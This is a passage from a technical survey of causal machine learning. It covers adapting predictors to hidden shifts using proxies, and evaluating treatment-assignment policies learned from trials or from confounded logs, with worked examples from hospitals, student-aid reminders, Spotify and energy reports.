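With a concept variable C, the hidden variable can be continuous, and the analyst doesn't have to know how many groups there are. However, the second hospital must now record W and C for a sample of its patients. Without C, the method needs at least as many source hospitals as there are hidden groups, and if the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number is enough in general.

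In three simulated tasks without concepts, the method's AUROC was 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, compared with 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848 for standard training on the pooled sources. The difference in the third task is about as large as the variation between runs.

Tsai and colleagues also used real chest X-rays, which they resampled to create a shift. In the source data, 10% of women and 90% of men had a clear X-ray, and they then changed these proportions. Age was the proxy and the radiologist's report was the concept. Adaptation recovered much of the lost accuracy when it used the reports. When it used two source domains and no reports, it did no better than similar models trained only on the sources. The first result is less useful in practice because the labels also came from the reports, so a hospital that has the reports could probably extract the labels itself.

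*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs one proxy at the first hospital, only the features at the second, and no concepts at either. The method trains a separate predictor for each hidden group and reweights these predictors to match the mix of groups at the second hospital. Instead of using concepts, it relies on the assumption that every hidden group includes some patients whose features make their membership almost certain. This assumption is more plausible with hundreds of informative features than with a single postcode.

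A proxy may also miss some differences altogether. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an expert drone inspector who rates two manufacturers the same because she can't tell their quality apart. Completeness then fails, but they prove that the data can still determine the right predictor if the source domains mix the distinguishable groups in different enough ways and, roughly, the differences the proxy misses don't matter for the outcome.

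Rahiminasab and colleagues tested this on five datasets, with five sizes of shift each. In 14 of the 25 comparisons, Tsai and colleagues' method did worse than a standard model trained on a few labels from the new domain. Rahiminasab and colleagues' method, which also uses a few of those labels and chooses which proxy measurements to collect, did better than the standard model in 24. They simulated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome in all five datasets, so the tests can't measure how often real shifts take this form.

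An adapted predictor still doesn't estimate a causal effect. In the example, moving a patient to another postcode would not affect her blood sugar. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) addresses the separate problem of estimating an intervention's effect in a new domain, using proxies.

### Ignoring what the hidden variable can change

Another option is to leave the unstable information out of the prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

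f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) stands for the features as they would have been if Z had been z. Suppose a shop wants to predict from a review's text whether readers will find it helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. But if book reviews are both more positive and more often marked as helpful, a standard model will learn to rely on sentiment, and it will do worse when the mix of products changes.

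Nobody observes the same review with two sentiments, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that any invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data. If the text influences the outcome, as with helpfulness, and a hidden confounder links sentiment to the outcome, predictions must be independent of sentiment. If the outcome influences the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, predictions must be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same outcome. A penalty during training can enforce either condition if the data include sentiment or a proxy for it, but satisfying the condition does not guarantee invariance.

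Their theorem covers domains in which only the non-causal link between Z and the outcome changes and the overall outcome rate stays the same. When the outcome influences the features, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant predictor in every such domain. When the features influence the outcome, this holds only under further conditions.

A predictor that isn't invariant may still be better. In the postcode example, an invariant predictor would have to ignore postcode, the only feature, and give everyone a risk of 50%. At the second hospital, 74% of patients have high blood sugar. (The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the overall rate has changed.)

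On Amazon reviews, the accuracy of standard models fell steeply as the link between sentiment and the label reversed, and for helpfulness it fell below chance. The right penalty made accuracy much more stable, though somewhat lower in the training domain. The wrong penalty could do harm. It made predictions of a product's category more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. Analysts therefore need to know whether the features influence the outcome or the outcome influences the features.

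Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, remove the need to record Z, but they require several training domains and an outcome that influences the features. Their predictor for domain e is

fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ · h(X)

The function g is meant to capture the stable information and h the unstable information. Only the multiplier Mᵉ changes between domains. Training penalizes any association between g and h among examples with the same label. In a new domain, the analyst starts with g alone, then fits Mᵉ once she has a few labels.

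In the simplest simulation, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. A second agrees 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the new one. Standard training relies on the second feature and is 10% accurate in the new domain, while a model that uses only the stable first feature is 75% accurate. After ten labels, accuracy rises to 89% because the model reverses the second feature, which then agrees with the label 90% of the time.

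| Accuracy in the new domain | Standard training | IRM | Jiang and Veitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with misleading colours | 28.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| Sketches, after training on paintings, cartoons and photographs | 65.4% | 65.6% | 62.1% |

The tumour result is the most persuasive, because the differences between hospitals are real. The digits test was easier than it looks, since the researchers chose the settings using a domain where the colours were already misleading. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the method failed on sketches because all the training images were in colour.

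### Standard training on tables and clinical notes

Reddy and colleagues argue that when a hidden variable changes how the features relate to the outcome, a model should learn how that relationship differs between domains rather than rely on invariance alone. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding each domain's summary statistics, such as the feature's mean, corrects the sign.

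Their proof of the general claim is less convincing. It implies that the features contain as much information about the outcome in the pooled data as they do, on average, within each domain. In the postcode example, with equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, postcode provides 0.14 bits of information about blood sugar in the pooled records but 0.11 bits within hospitals. (The theorem also requires a direct influence between postcode and blood sugar, but a tiny one would barely change these figures.)

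The comparison on eight tables of real data doesn't depend on the proof. Group DRO, one of the methods tested, minimises the error in the worst training domain, and VREx penalises differences in error between training domains.

| Method | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, standard training | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, standard training | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
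| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

Standard training did best in both columns. IRM and VREx were already far behind in the training domains, so most of their disadvantage is not due to the shift. These figures are averages over random settings, which may particularly disadvantage methods that depend on penalty strength.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on text from several sources, such as notes from two clinics, one of which deliberately collected cases of drug abuse. A model can learn to predict drug abuse from that clinic's style, then overestimate the rate when the clinic returns to routine sampling. The toolkit includes 19 training methods and creates shifts of a chosen strength by resampling real notes and online comments. Standard training failed under these shifts. Removing the link between source and label from the training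 data gave strong results, for example by sampling the notes so that both clinics have the same share of positive cases. This requires knowing the source of each training note, so it would not help with a variable that nobody recorded.

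## Effect estimates against outcome predictions in choosing whom to treat

Effect estimates can be used to choose whom to treat, as well as for prediction. When treatment is free, the best policy depends only on the sign of each CATE. Even in a randomised trial, where there is no confounding, a more accurate CATE estimate can lead to a worse policy than a less accurate one, or than a model that doesn't estimate effects at all.

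### Decision error and estimation error

Suppose a drug would improve a patient's outcome by 1 unit. One model estimates the effect as +5 and another as −0.1. The second model is far more accurate, with a squared error of 1.21 against 16 for the first. But a doctor who relied on it would withhold the drug, while the first model would lead the doctor to give it, which is the right decision.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue from cases like this that analysts should judge a policy by its regret, which is the outcome lost by following it instead of the best policy, π*:

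Regret(π) = E[Y(π*(X)) − Y(π(X))]

Suppose a policy gives a yes-or-no treatment to everyone whose estimated CATE is positive. Each wrong choice reduces the expected outcome by the absolute value of that person's true CATE. An estimate with the wrong sign must be off by at least that amount, so the policy's regret can't exceed the average absolute error in the estimated effects. A model that estimates effects very accurately therefore gives a nearly optimal policy, but a model with large errors can also give an optimal policy if the errors never change a sign.

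Bias and noise also affect decisions differently than they affect mean squared error. If the true effect is 1, an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1 has the wrong sign 16% of the time. An estimate that is 2 units too high on average, with a standard error of 0.5, has over four times the mean squared error but almost never has the wrong sign. But for a patient whose true effect is −1, the same bias and standard error would lead to the wrong choice 98% of the time.

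Fitting a model with limited flexibility also involves choosing which differences between people to represent. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a decision tree that can split people only once. In a version with round numbers, a third of patients lose 1 unit from a treatment, a third gain 2 and a third gain 10. The split with the smallest squared error separates the patients who gain 10 from the rest. The other two groups have an average effect of +0.5, so the resulting policy treats everyone, for an average gain of 3.67. Separating the patients who lose 1 gives about seven times the squared error, but the policy treats only those who benefit, for an average gain of 4.

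These arguments have limits. If the drug costs the equivalent of 2 units of outcome, the first patient shouldn't get it, so the estimate of −0.1 leads to the right choice and the estimate of +5 to the wrong one. A hospital that can afford to treat only half its patients has to rank them, and if some cost more to treat than others, it also needs to know the benefit per dollar. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a housing subsidy that goes first to a protected group, except for people whose income it would barely raise or who would earn enough without it. Applying that rule requires predictions of both effects and outcomes, which a model that has learned only which treatment to assign doesn't provide.

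### Estimating a policy's value from a trial

Nobody can calculate regret from real data, because the best policy is unknown. But an analyst with data from a randomised trial can estimate a policy's value from the people who happened to get the treatment that the policy would have given them:

estimated value = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(xᵢ) = tᵢ] · yᵢ / P(tᵢ)

The bracket is 1 if person i's treatment matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. P(tᵢ) is the probability that the trial assigned that treatment. If a quarter of patients got drug A, each match on A counts four times, to make up for the similar patients who got B. This method, called inverse weighting, doesn't require a model of the outcome. Its estimate is right on average for any policy chosen in advance, because the weight cancels the chance of a match.

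The disadvantage is noise, since the estimate ignores everyone whose treatment doesn't match and gives large weights to rare treatments. Doubly robust scores reduce the noise by adding predicted outcomes. Let f₁ and f₀ be a person's predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and p the probability of treatment. Her score is

if treated: f₁ − f₀ + (y − f₁)/p

if untreated: f₁ − f₀ − (y − f₀)/(1 − p)

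Melnychuk and colleagues applied this same correction to pretrained networks, but here it is calculated for each person. The sum of the scores of the people a policy would treat, divided by the total number of people, estimates the policy's gain over treating no one.

For example, suppose a trial sends reminders to half of a group of students, and a model correctly predicts that 43% will file a form with a reminder and 37% without one. A reminded student who files gets a doubly robust score of 0.06 + 0.57/0.5 = 1.20, and one who doesn't file gets 0.06 − 0.43/0.5 = −0.80. Plain inverse weighting would give reminded students 2 if they file and 0 if they don't, and students without reminders −2 if they file and 0 if they don't. Both sets of scores average 0.06, the true effect, across all students, but the doubly robust scores have about 40% less variance.

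In a trial the treatment probabilities are known, so the average score is right even if the outcome predictions are poor. With observational data, the average score is right if either the estimated probabilities or the predictions are right, provided the records contain every confounder. In either case, the analyst should test a policy on people whose data weren't used to create it. If she tests it on the same people, it will look better than it is, because it has partly adapted to chance patterns in their outcomes.

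### The Jobs benchmark

The Jobs benchmark measures both kinds of error. Its job-training trial has 297 trainees and 425 controls, and its observational comparison group has 2,490 people. Methods learn from all these people, but the evaluation uses only the trial. Policy risk is 1 minus the estimated value of treating everyone with a positive estimated effect. The outcome is having a job, so a risk of 0.25 means an estimated 25% of people would be out of work under the policy.

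Louizos and colleagues report the following results on new people, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Method | Error in average effect on trainees | Policy risk |
|---|---|---|
| CEVAE | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Causal forest | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual regression | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.23 |

CEVAE, the autoencoder that infers a hidden confounder, estimated the average effect most accurately, but only one of the other nine methods had a higher policy risk. The two measures can differ because an average effect doesn't show who benefits. The logistic regression treats training as one more feature, so its estimated effect has the same sign for everyone, and its policy must be to train everybody or nobody. CEVAE's personalised policy did no better than this uniform one. CEVAE's risk was only 0.15 on the people used to fit it, which shows why policies need to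 be tested on new people.

The trial is too small to rank the policies precisely. Only about half of its 722 participants happened to get the treatment that a typical policy would choose, so each risk estimate has a standard error of at least two percentage points. The difference between risks of 0.23 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) uses much more data, from over 53,000 community college students in New York, who have to renew their application for federal financial aid each year. In randomised trials in 2017 and 2018, some of them received reminders by text and email. The reminders raised the share of students who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018.

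The researchers then asked which students to remind if a college could remind only half of them. They used the 2017 trial, in which half the students had received reminders, and evaluated each policy with doubly robust scores on students whose data had not shaped it. These are the shares of the full gain, the gain from reminding everyone, that each policy would achieve:

| Students reminded first | Share of the full gain | 95% interval |
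|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | – |
| Lowest predicted chance of filing | Under 33% | – |
| Largest estimated effect (causal forest) | 68% | 60% to 77% |
| Intermediate predicted chance of filing | 75% | 67% to 84% |

Reminding the students with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest, would raise the share who file from 36.5% to 41.2%. Reminding those least likely to file would raise it only to about 38.5%, significantly less than the causal forest and also less than picking students at random. This policy is intuitive because these students have the most room to improve, and a college could adopt it without running a trial. Walsh (2024), in *A.I. Can Help “Personalize” Policies to Reach the Right People*, quotes Spiess as saying that it would have meant pursuing "exactly the wrong people". Reminding those most likely to file did well, and beat the causal forest when a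 large share of students got reminders.

The best policy in the table combines an outcome prediction with a very simple causal model:

log-odds of filing = α(x) + β · reminder

A random forest predicts α(x), each student's log-odds of filing without a reminder, and the trial provides a single number, β, for how much a reminder adds to every student's log-odds. A constant shift in log-odds changes the probability most in the middle of the range. With β = 0.25, which raises a 37% chance of filing to 43%, a student with a 50% chance gains about 6 points, one with a 5% chance gains 1.3, and one with a 90% chance gains 2.

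This result gives only qualified support for outcome prediction over effect estimation. Predictions of who would file without reminders can't show whether a college should start with the students whose chances are low, intermediate or high, which the researchers learned from the trial. The intervals for the two best policies also overlap considerably, so the simple model's advantage over the causal forest is less certain than its advantage over random choice.

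The causal forest's estimates were not very accurate, but they ranked students well enough to be useful. The slope relating its predicted differences in effect to the real ones was 0.76 (standard error 0.23), where 1 would be perfect. The quarter of students with the largest predicted effects responded slightly less than the next quarter, but the difference was within the margin of error.

In simulations based on the same students, the simple model did best when effects varied about as much as the causal forest had estimated, or less, while the forest did best when they varied three times as much. Halving the sample put the forest further behind when effects didn't vary much. A more flexible model, which used both the predicted outcome and the forest's estimate, stayed close to the better of the two in most of these settings.

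The researchers found no evidence that reminders discouraged anyone from filing. A college that could send them freely should therefore remind everyone, and a model would only need to get the sign of the effect right. Ranking students is useful only if sending reminders uses up something limited, such as students' attention.

A college might also care most about the students who are likely to lose their aid, even if reminders rarely help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to prioritize people in need, and that baseline risk is much easier to estimate than an effect. Athey and colleagues suggest giving more weight to these students' outcomes when choosing a policy, or using effect estimates to identify the students reminders don't help and designing something better for them.

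### When predicted outcomes can stand in for effects

Fernández-Loría and Provost list three conditions that favour outcome predictions: outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the decision only requires a ranking. Their online advertising example uses data from the company Criteo on almost 14 million users, 85% of whom were randomly assigned to see an advertisement. One decision tree estimated the advertisement's effect on purchases. Another predicted purchases without the advertisement, using only users not assigned to see it, so it had less than a sixth as much data.

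On held-out users, the tree trained to predict purchases identified the people the advertisement affected most better than the causal tree did. The same features predicted both purchases and effects, but the signal for purchases was much less noisy. The authors expect the causal tree to do better with enough data, though collecting it might cost too much.

Predicted outcomes don't always correlate with treatment effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a 2003 study by Black and colleagues in which a better model of how long people would draw unemployment benefits didn't help identify the people the programme helped most, because predicted duration was generally unrelated to the effects. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study of customer retention by Eva Ascarza, which found that targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse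 than targeting those with the largest estimated effects.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they analyse trials. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, compared two approaches in simulated trials of 500 to 5,000 patients, each with six characteristics. Risk modelling first predicts each patient's risk without treatment, then lets the treatment's effect depend only on that risk. Effect modelling lets every characteristic change the effect separately. Risk modelling was more accurate in most simulations, even when its assumptions didn't fully hold, but its advantage shrank as the trials got larger. The comparison measured errors in the estimated effects and did not measure the value of the resulting policies.

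Philipona and colleagues also show why the student-aid model wouldn't suit every treatment. If a drug halves everyone's risk, a 90% risk falls by 45 percentage points and a 50% risk falls by 25, so doctors should treat the patients at highest risk first. A model with a constant shift in log-odds would put patients at intermediate risk first. Risk modelling avoids this error by letting the shift depend on baseline risk.

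### Learning assignments directly

If accurate estimates aren't the goal, a model can learn the policy itself. The method treats each available treatment as a class and trains a classifier to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(xᵢ) ≠ tᵢ] · yᵢ / P(tᵢ)

This is the weighted outcome of everyone whose treatment doesn't match the policy. The data fix the total over matches and mismatches, so minimising the mismatched part is the same as maximising the inverse-weighted estimate of the policy's value.

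Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested this at Spotify. Each time a user opened one of the playlists in the study, a randomly chosen recommender system selected and ranked the songs. Spotify's existing system was chosen 86.68% of the time, and each of three new systems 4.44% of the time. The data contain 770 million such events. The researchers trained decision trees to choose the system that would lead to the most songs streamed, based on country, device platform, subscription type, playlist and time since joining.

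No single system was significantly better than the existing one for everybody, but choosing a system for each user increased streaming. The researchers trained the trees in three ways and tested each on all three tasks:

| What the tree learned to predict | Error on outcomes | Error on effects | Increase in streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Effects | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
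| Best assignment | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

Each tree did best at the task it was trained for. The tree with the largest error in estimating effects chose the best assignments, and its increase in streams was nearly 30% larger than either other tree's. The trees' effect errors look almost identical because most of each error comes from noise that no model could predict.

The training objective still matters with 770 million events because the five features can form up to 10,944 combinations. That leaves an average of about 3,100 events per combination for each new system, and many fewer for rare combinations. Each of those events also gets a weight of 22.5 in the estimated value, compared with 1.15 for events from the existing system.

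The advantage of learning assignments directly depended on the model and the data. With only two or three features, it did about as well as one or both of the alternatives. With random forests, which average many trees to reduce noise, it was no longer significantly better than predicting outcomes. The researchers also chose each tree's settings, such as its size, by its own training objective. Some of the difference might therefore disappear if an analyst trained an outcome or effect model as usual but chose its settings by estimated policy value. Athey and colleagues did something like this when they tuned their causal forest for targeting.

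### Home energy reports and the cost of treatment

The clearest recent field evidence for effect estimates comes from a treatment with a substantial cost. Eversource, an electric utility in New England, sends some customers regular reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) analysed 15 waves of randomised trials of these reports, with about 900,000 households. The reports reduced electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, and a causal forest estimated that households' savings ranged from about 1 to 33 kWh.

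Every one of these estimates has the right sign, but deciding who should get a report also depends on whether the savings are large enough to justify the cost. A year of reports costs $7 per household, and the researchers value a kWh saved at 6.5 cents, including the environmental benefit. Saving 9 kWh a month is therefore worth $7.02 a year, about the cost of the reports. Saving 1 kWh a month is worth 78 cents a year, and saving 33 is worth $25.74. The researchers add a prediction of what each household would pay to receive the reports, then treat those whose total benefit exceeds $7.

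They trained the forest on half the households and tested its policy on the other half:

| Policy | Households sent reports | Net benefit per household in the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual assignment | 102,853 | $0.58 |
| Causal forest | 66,256 | $2.79 |

The forest's policy produced nearly five times the net benefit of the actual assignment while sending about a third fewer reports. The actual assignment was random within each wave, so this comparison shows the value of targeting rather than of causal forests in particular. A much simpler model, in which the effect depends only on a household's electricity use before the trial, did nearly as well. The forest's benefits were 9.8% higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

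The simple model can rank households by previous electricity use, since heavier users tend to save more, but it still needs data from the trial to determine how much use justifies a $7 report.

In a harder test, Knittel and Stolper trained the models on households that joined in 2014, then used them to choose whom to treat among those that joined in 2015 and 2016. The later households used less electricity and had larger homes. The forest again did best, with almost three times the net benefit of the actual assignment, and the simple model was again within the margin of error of the forest. The most complicated regression, which let the effect depend on 14 characteristics, their squares and their products, selected no households for treatment.

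## Learning policies from logs with hidden confounding

The student-aid, Spotify and energy-report policies came from randomised data, so the analysts knew each person's chance of getting each treatment. Many companies have similar data without running a formal trial, because their software makes some choices at random and records the probabilities. Hospital records lack these probabilities, and doctors may have chosen treatments using information that isn't in the records.

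### Logs with known action probabilities

An automated system that picks advertisements can use only a visitor's recorded features and a random number. Nothing unrecorded can influence both its choice and the visitor's response, so an analyst doesn't need to model confounding. Inverse weighting is enough, as long as the system sometimes made the choices the new policy would make.

The difficulty comes when the analyst searches many policies for the best one. Suppose a website randomly showed advertisement A to 98% of 10,000 visitors and B to the other 2%, and 500 people clicked on A and 12 on B. Inverse weighting estimates a click rate of 5.1% if everyone saw A and 6.0% if everyone saw B. But the estimate for B rests on 12 clicks, each weighted by 50, and its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for A. A search over thousands of policies will tend to pick ones like B,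 whose estimates may be high by luck.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, subtract a penalty for this uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method chooses the policy π that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ · min(M, π(tᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ) − λ · √(Var(π)/n)

Here pᵢ is the logged probability of the action taken, M is a cap on the weights, and Var(π) is the variance of the terms in the sum. With λ = 1 and M too large to limit any weight, A scores 4.9% and B scores 4.3%, so the method keeps A. B might still be the better advertisement, and the company could find out by showing it more often.

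The scale of the outcomes also affects which policy looks best. A policy that never repeats any logged choice has an estimated outcome of zero, which is the best possible estimate if the analyst records losses as positive numbers, but the worst possible if the analyst records rewards from 0 to 1.

Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, with high probability, every policy's true value is at least its estimate minus a multiple of the penalty and a term that shrinks as the log grows. They turned the principle into an algorithm called POEM. In their tests on multi-label classification problems, it generalised substantially better than earlier methods, but they did not test it on a live system. The method can't learn about actions the old system never tried, so even unlimited data may lead to a bad policy. The old system's random choices help most when they include the actions that turn out well.

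### When the choice depended on something unrecorded

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), by Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl, uses a casino example to show how logs can mislead. In a simplified version, half the gamblers are drawn to each of two slot machines. The casino can tell which machine a gambler is drawn to, and it makes that machine pay out 15% of the time for him and the other one 45%.

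In the logs, gamblers win 15% of the time on each machine, because they play the one they are drawn to. In a trial that assigned machines by coin flip, they would win 30% of the time on each.

Inverse weighting doesn't help if the analyst can estimate only the overall share of gamblers on each machine, because everyone then gets a weight of 2, so the estimates stay at 15%. The variance penalty doesn't help either, because it shrinks as the log grows but the error remains.

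So far both machines look equally bad in the logs, which doesn't lead to a wrong choice. Now suppose everyone wins 20% of the time on machine 2. Machine 2 then looks better in the logs, with a win rate of 20% against 15% for machine 1, but sending everyone to machine 1 would produce a win rate of 30%.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a medical version. Experienced doctors may choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Such patients do badly whatever the treatment, so it can look harmful in the records even if it helps.

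Hidden confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study of hormone replacement therapy alongside a randomised trial. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. But the researchers had to stop the trial's hormone treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously common among the women taking it. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

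### Guaranteeing an improvement over current practice

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) allow for hidden confounding but assume a limit on its strength. They then look for a policy that beats current practice under every kind of confounding within that limit.

Kallus and Zhou limit hidden confounding with a number Γ. An analyst can estimate a patient's odds of treatment from her recorded features, but her true odds may also depend on how she would respond, because the doctor knew something relevant and unrecorded. They assume that the true odds are between 1/Γ and Γ times the estimated odds. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 1.5, a patient with an estimated 50% chance of treatment could have a true chance anywhere from 40% to 60%, so her weight could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.5.

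Let π₀ be the baseline policy, such as treating no one, and let lower outcomes be better. The method chooses the policy that minimises

max over W of Σₜ [ Σᵢ Wᵢ · (π(t | xᵢ) − π₀(t | xᵢ)) · yᵢ ] / [ Σᵢ Wᵢ ]

where both inner sums run over the patients who received treatment t, and W ranges over all the weights that Γ allows. The expression inside the maximum estimates how much worse the new policy is than the baseline. Dividing by the sum of the weights means that confounding affects the result only when it changes the balance between patients.

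If π is the same as π₀, the expression is zero for any weights, so the minimum can't be above zero when the baseline is among the policies considered. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the minimum is clearly negative, the analyst knows that the new policy is better than the baseline under all the confounding allowed.

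In the casino example, suppose the baseline policy sends everyone to machine 1. Because the gamblers split evenly between the machines, each machine's true odds of winning can differ from its logged odds by up to a factor of Γ. At Γ = 1.2, machine 1's true win rate could be as high as 17.5% and machine 2's as low as 17.2%, so the method keeps the baseline. A naive analyst would switch everyone to machine 2, cutting the win rate from 30% to 20%. The confounding in the example is much stronger than 1.2, at Γ = 3, since gamblers who would win on machine 1 have only a 25% chance of choosing it.

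But if the baseline is machine 2, the method keeps machine 2 at any Γ and misses a gain of 10 percentage points. It switches only when an improvement is guaranteed, and the logs contain no evidence for this one.

#### The hormone therapy test

Kallus and Zhou first tried the method on simulated data with 200 patients per dataset and confounding of Γ = 1.5, where it did better than inverse weighting and causal forests. They then trained policies on the Women's Health Initiative observational study of 48,458 women and scored them on the 13,594 women in the initiative's trial. This second test is stronger evidence than a simulation because the confounding is real and the trial provides a fair way to score the policies.

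The outcome was partly invented. It was systolic blood pressure plus an adjustment for taking hormones, which stood for benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. The researchers varied the adjustment from −0.5 to −1.5, and lower totals were better. The results depended on its size:

- When hormones had little benefit, the robust method mostly treated no one, while inverse weighting did harm.
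- At intermediate values, roughly −0.7 to −1, the robust method could improve on treating no one if Γ was moderate. At −0.93, inverse weighting and a causal-forest policy both did worse than treating no one.
- When hormones helped almost everyone, the robust method was too cautious and did worse than inverse weighting.

The test therefore shows that the method can avoid harm from real confounding, but not that it would have prevented the extra heart disease, which the outcome didn't include. Kallus and Zhou could also see from the trial which values of Γ worked, whereas a hospital without a trial has to choose Γ in advance.

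They suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. Dropping a variable changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2, except for strong predictors such as age. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 appeared safe for confounding up to 1.2, but one trained with Γ = 1.05 did not. This method is useful only if the missing variables are no more important than the recorded ones, and we can't confirm that from the records.

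### Choosing treatments with proxies

With two valid proxies for the confounder, an analyst can estimate a policy's value itself instead of guarding against the worst case. She finds a bridge function h, whose average gives the average outcome under each treatment, and calculates

V(π) = E[h(π(X), W, X)]

where W is the outcome-side proxy. Even if the bridge fits well overall, it may still choose the wrong treatment. Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection*, study this problem for treatments that come in doses.

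Suppose two bridges imply these benefits for the same kind of patient:

| Dose | Share of past patients | True benefit | First bridge | Second bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 mg | 30% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 mg | 10% | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 40 mg | 10% | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Averaged over past patients, the first bridge has a squared error of 0.2 and the second 0.8. But the second leads to the best dose, 30 mg, while the first leads to 40 mg, which gives 1 unit less benefit. Doctors rarely used doses near 30 mg, so errors there barely affect this average.

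This is the familiar gap between accurate estimates and good decisions, but bridges complicate it because the data show only whether a bridge's errors average zero among patients with the same dose, features and treatment-side proxy. When the proxy is weak, a bridge that nearly meets this condition can still produce large errors in the estimated benefits.

Garriga and colleagues keep the same condition but give more weight to violations near the doses that matter:

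1. Fit a bridge, giving extra weight to patients on rare doses so that all doses count about equally.
2. Average it over the outcome-side proxy to get a curve of benefit against dose for each kind of patient.
3. Find the dose where each patient's curve is highest.
4. Fit the bridge again with more weight on patients whose actual dose was close to that one, then repeat steps 2 to 4.

A patient's weight is proportional to

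(1 + λ · K) / p(dose | features)

where K is large when her actual dose is close to the recommended one. The 1 keeps some weight on every dose in case the first recommendation was far off. Without it, the method chose worse doses in the tests.

The true bridge satisfies the condition at every dose, so if the model can represent it, it is best under any positive weights. The new training can therefore help only because real datasets are finite and models are imperfect. The paper also proves a bound on the benefit lost, but part of the bound depends on the range of doses and doesn't shrink with more data, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the method eventually finds the best dose.

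The researchers applied the weights to several existing methods for fitting bridges, including the neural estimator NMMR. They tested them on one fully simulated benchmark and one that combined real gene-expression data from cancer patients with simulated treatments. The weights generally reduced the benefit lost through wrong doses but hardly changed the error over the whole range of doses. Methods that ignored the proxy structure were consistently worse. Performance generally fell when the researchers degraded the proxies, though the weighted versions kept an advantage. Both benchmarks were built to contain valid proxies, whereas a hospital would have to find proxies and justify treating them as valid.

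#### A 65% gain from seeing the proxy

da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a large gain from a simpler use of proxies. They simulated three problems: choosing a drug dose, a price and an advertising bid. In the first, the best dose depends on a patient's hidden sensitivity, and the logged doses came from a biased guess at it. Their "causal" policy uses a noisy measurement of the sensitivity to choose the dose. Across the three problems, its average reward was 0.712, compared with 0.432 for a standard policy.

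However, the standard policy did not use the measurement, so much of the gain probably comes from this extra information. If sensitivity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a policy without the measurement can do no better than give everyone the middle dose, which is wrong by 0.25 on average. A policy that uses a measurement with a typical error of 0.1 would be wrong by about 0.08. This difference would exist even if the logged doses had been random, with no confounding to remove. A fair test of causal adjustment would give both policies the measurement.

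The measurement also halved the error in predicting rewards from the logs, from 0.39 to 0.20. But the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was only about 0.17.

### Combining logs with a trial

A trial can settle what the casino's logs can't, and the logs can also add something to the trial. In the version where both machines react to the gambler, the trial finds that machine 1 pays 30% on average. The logs show that it pays 15% to the half of gamblers who are drawn to it. If r is its win rate for the other half, then

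0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × r

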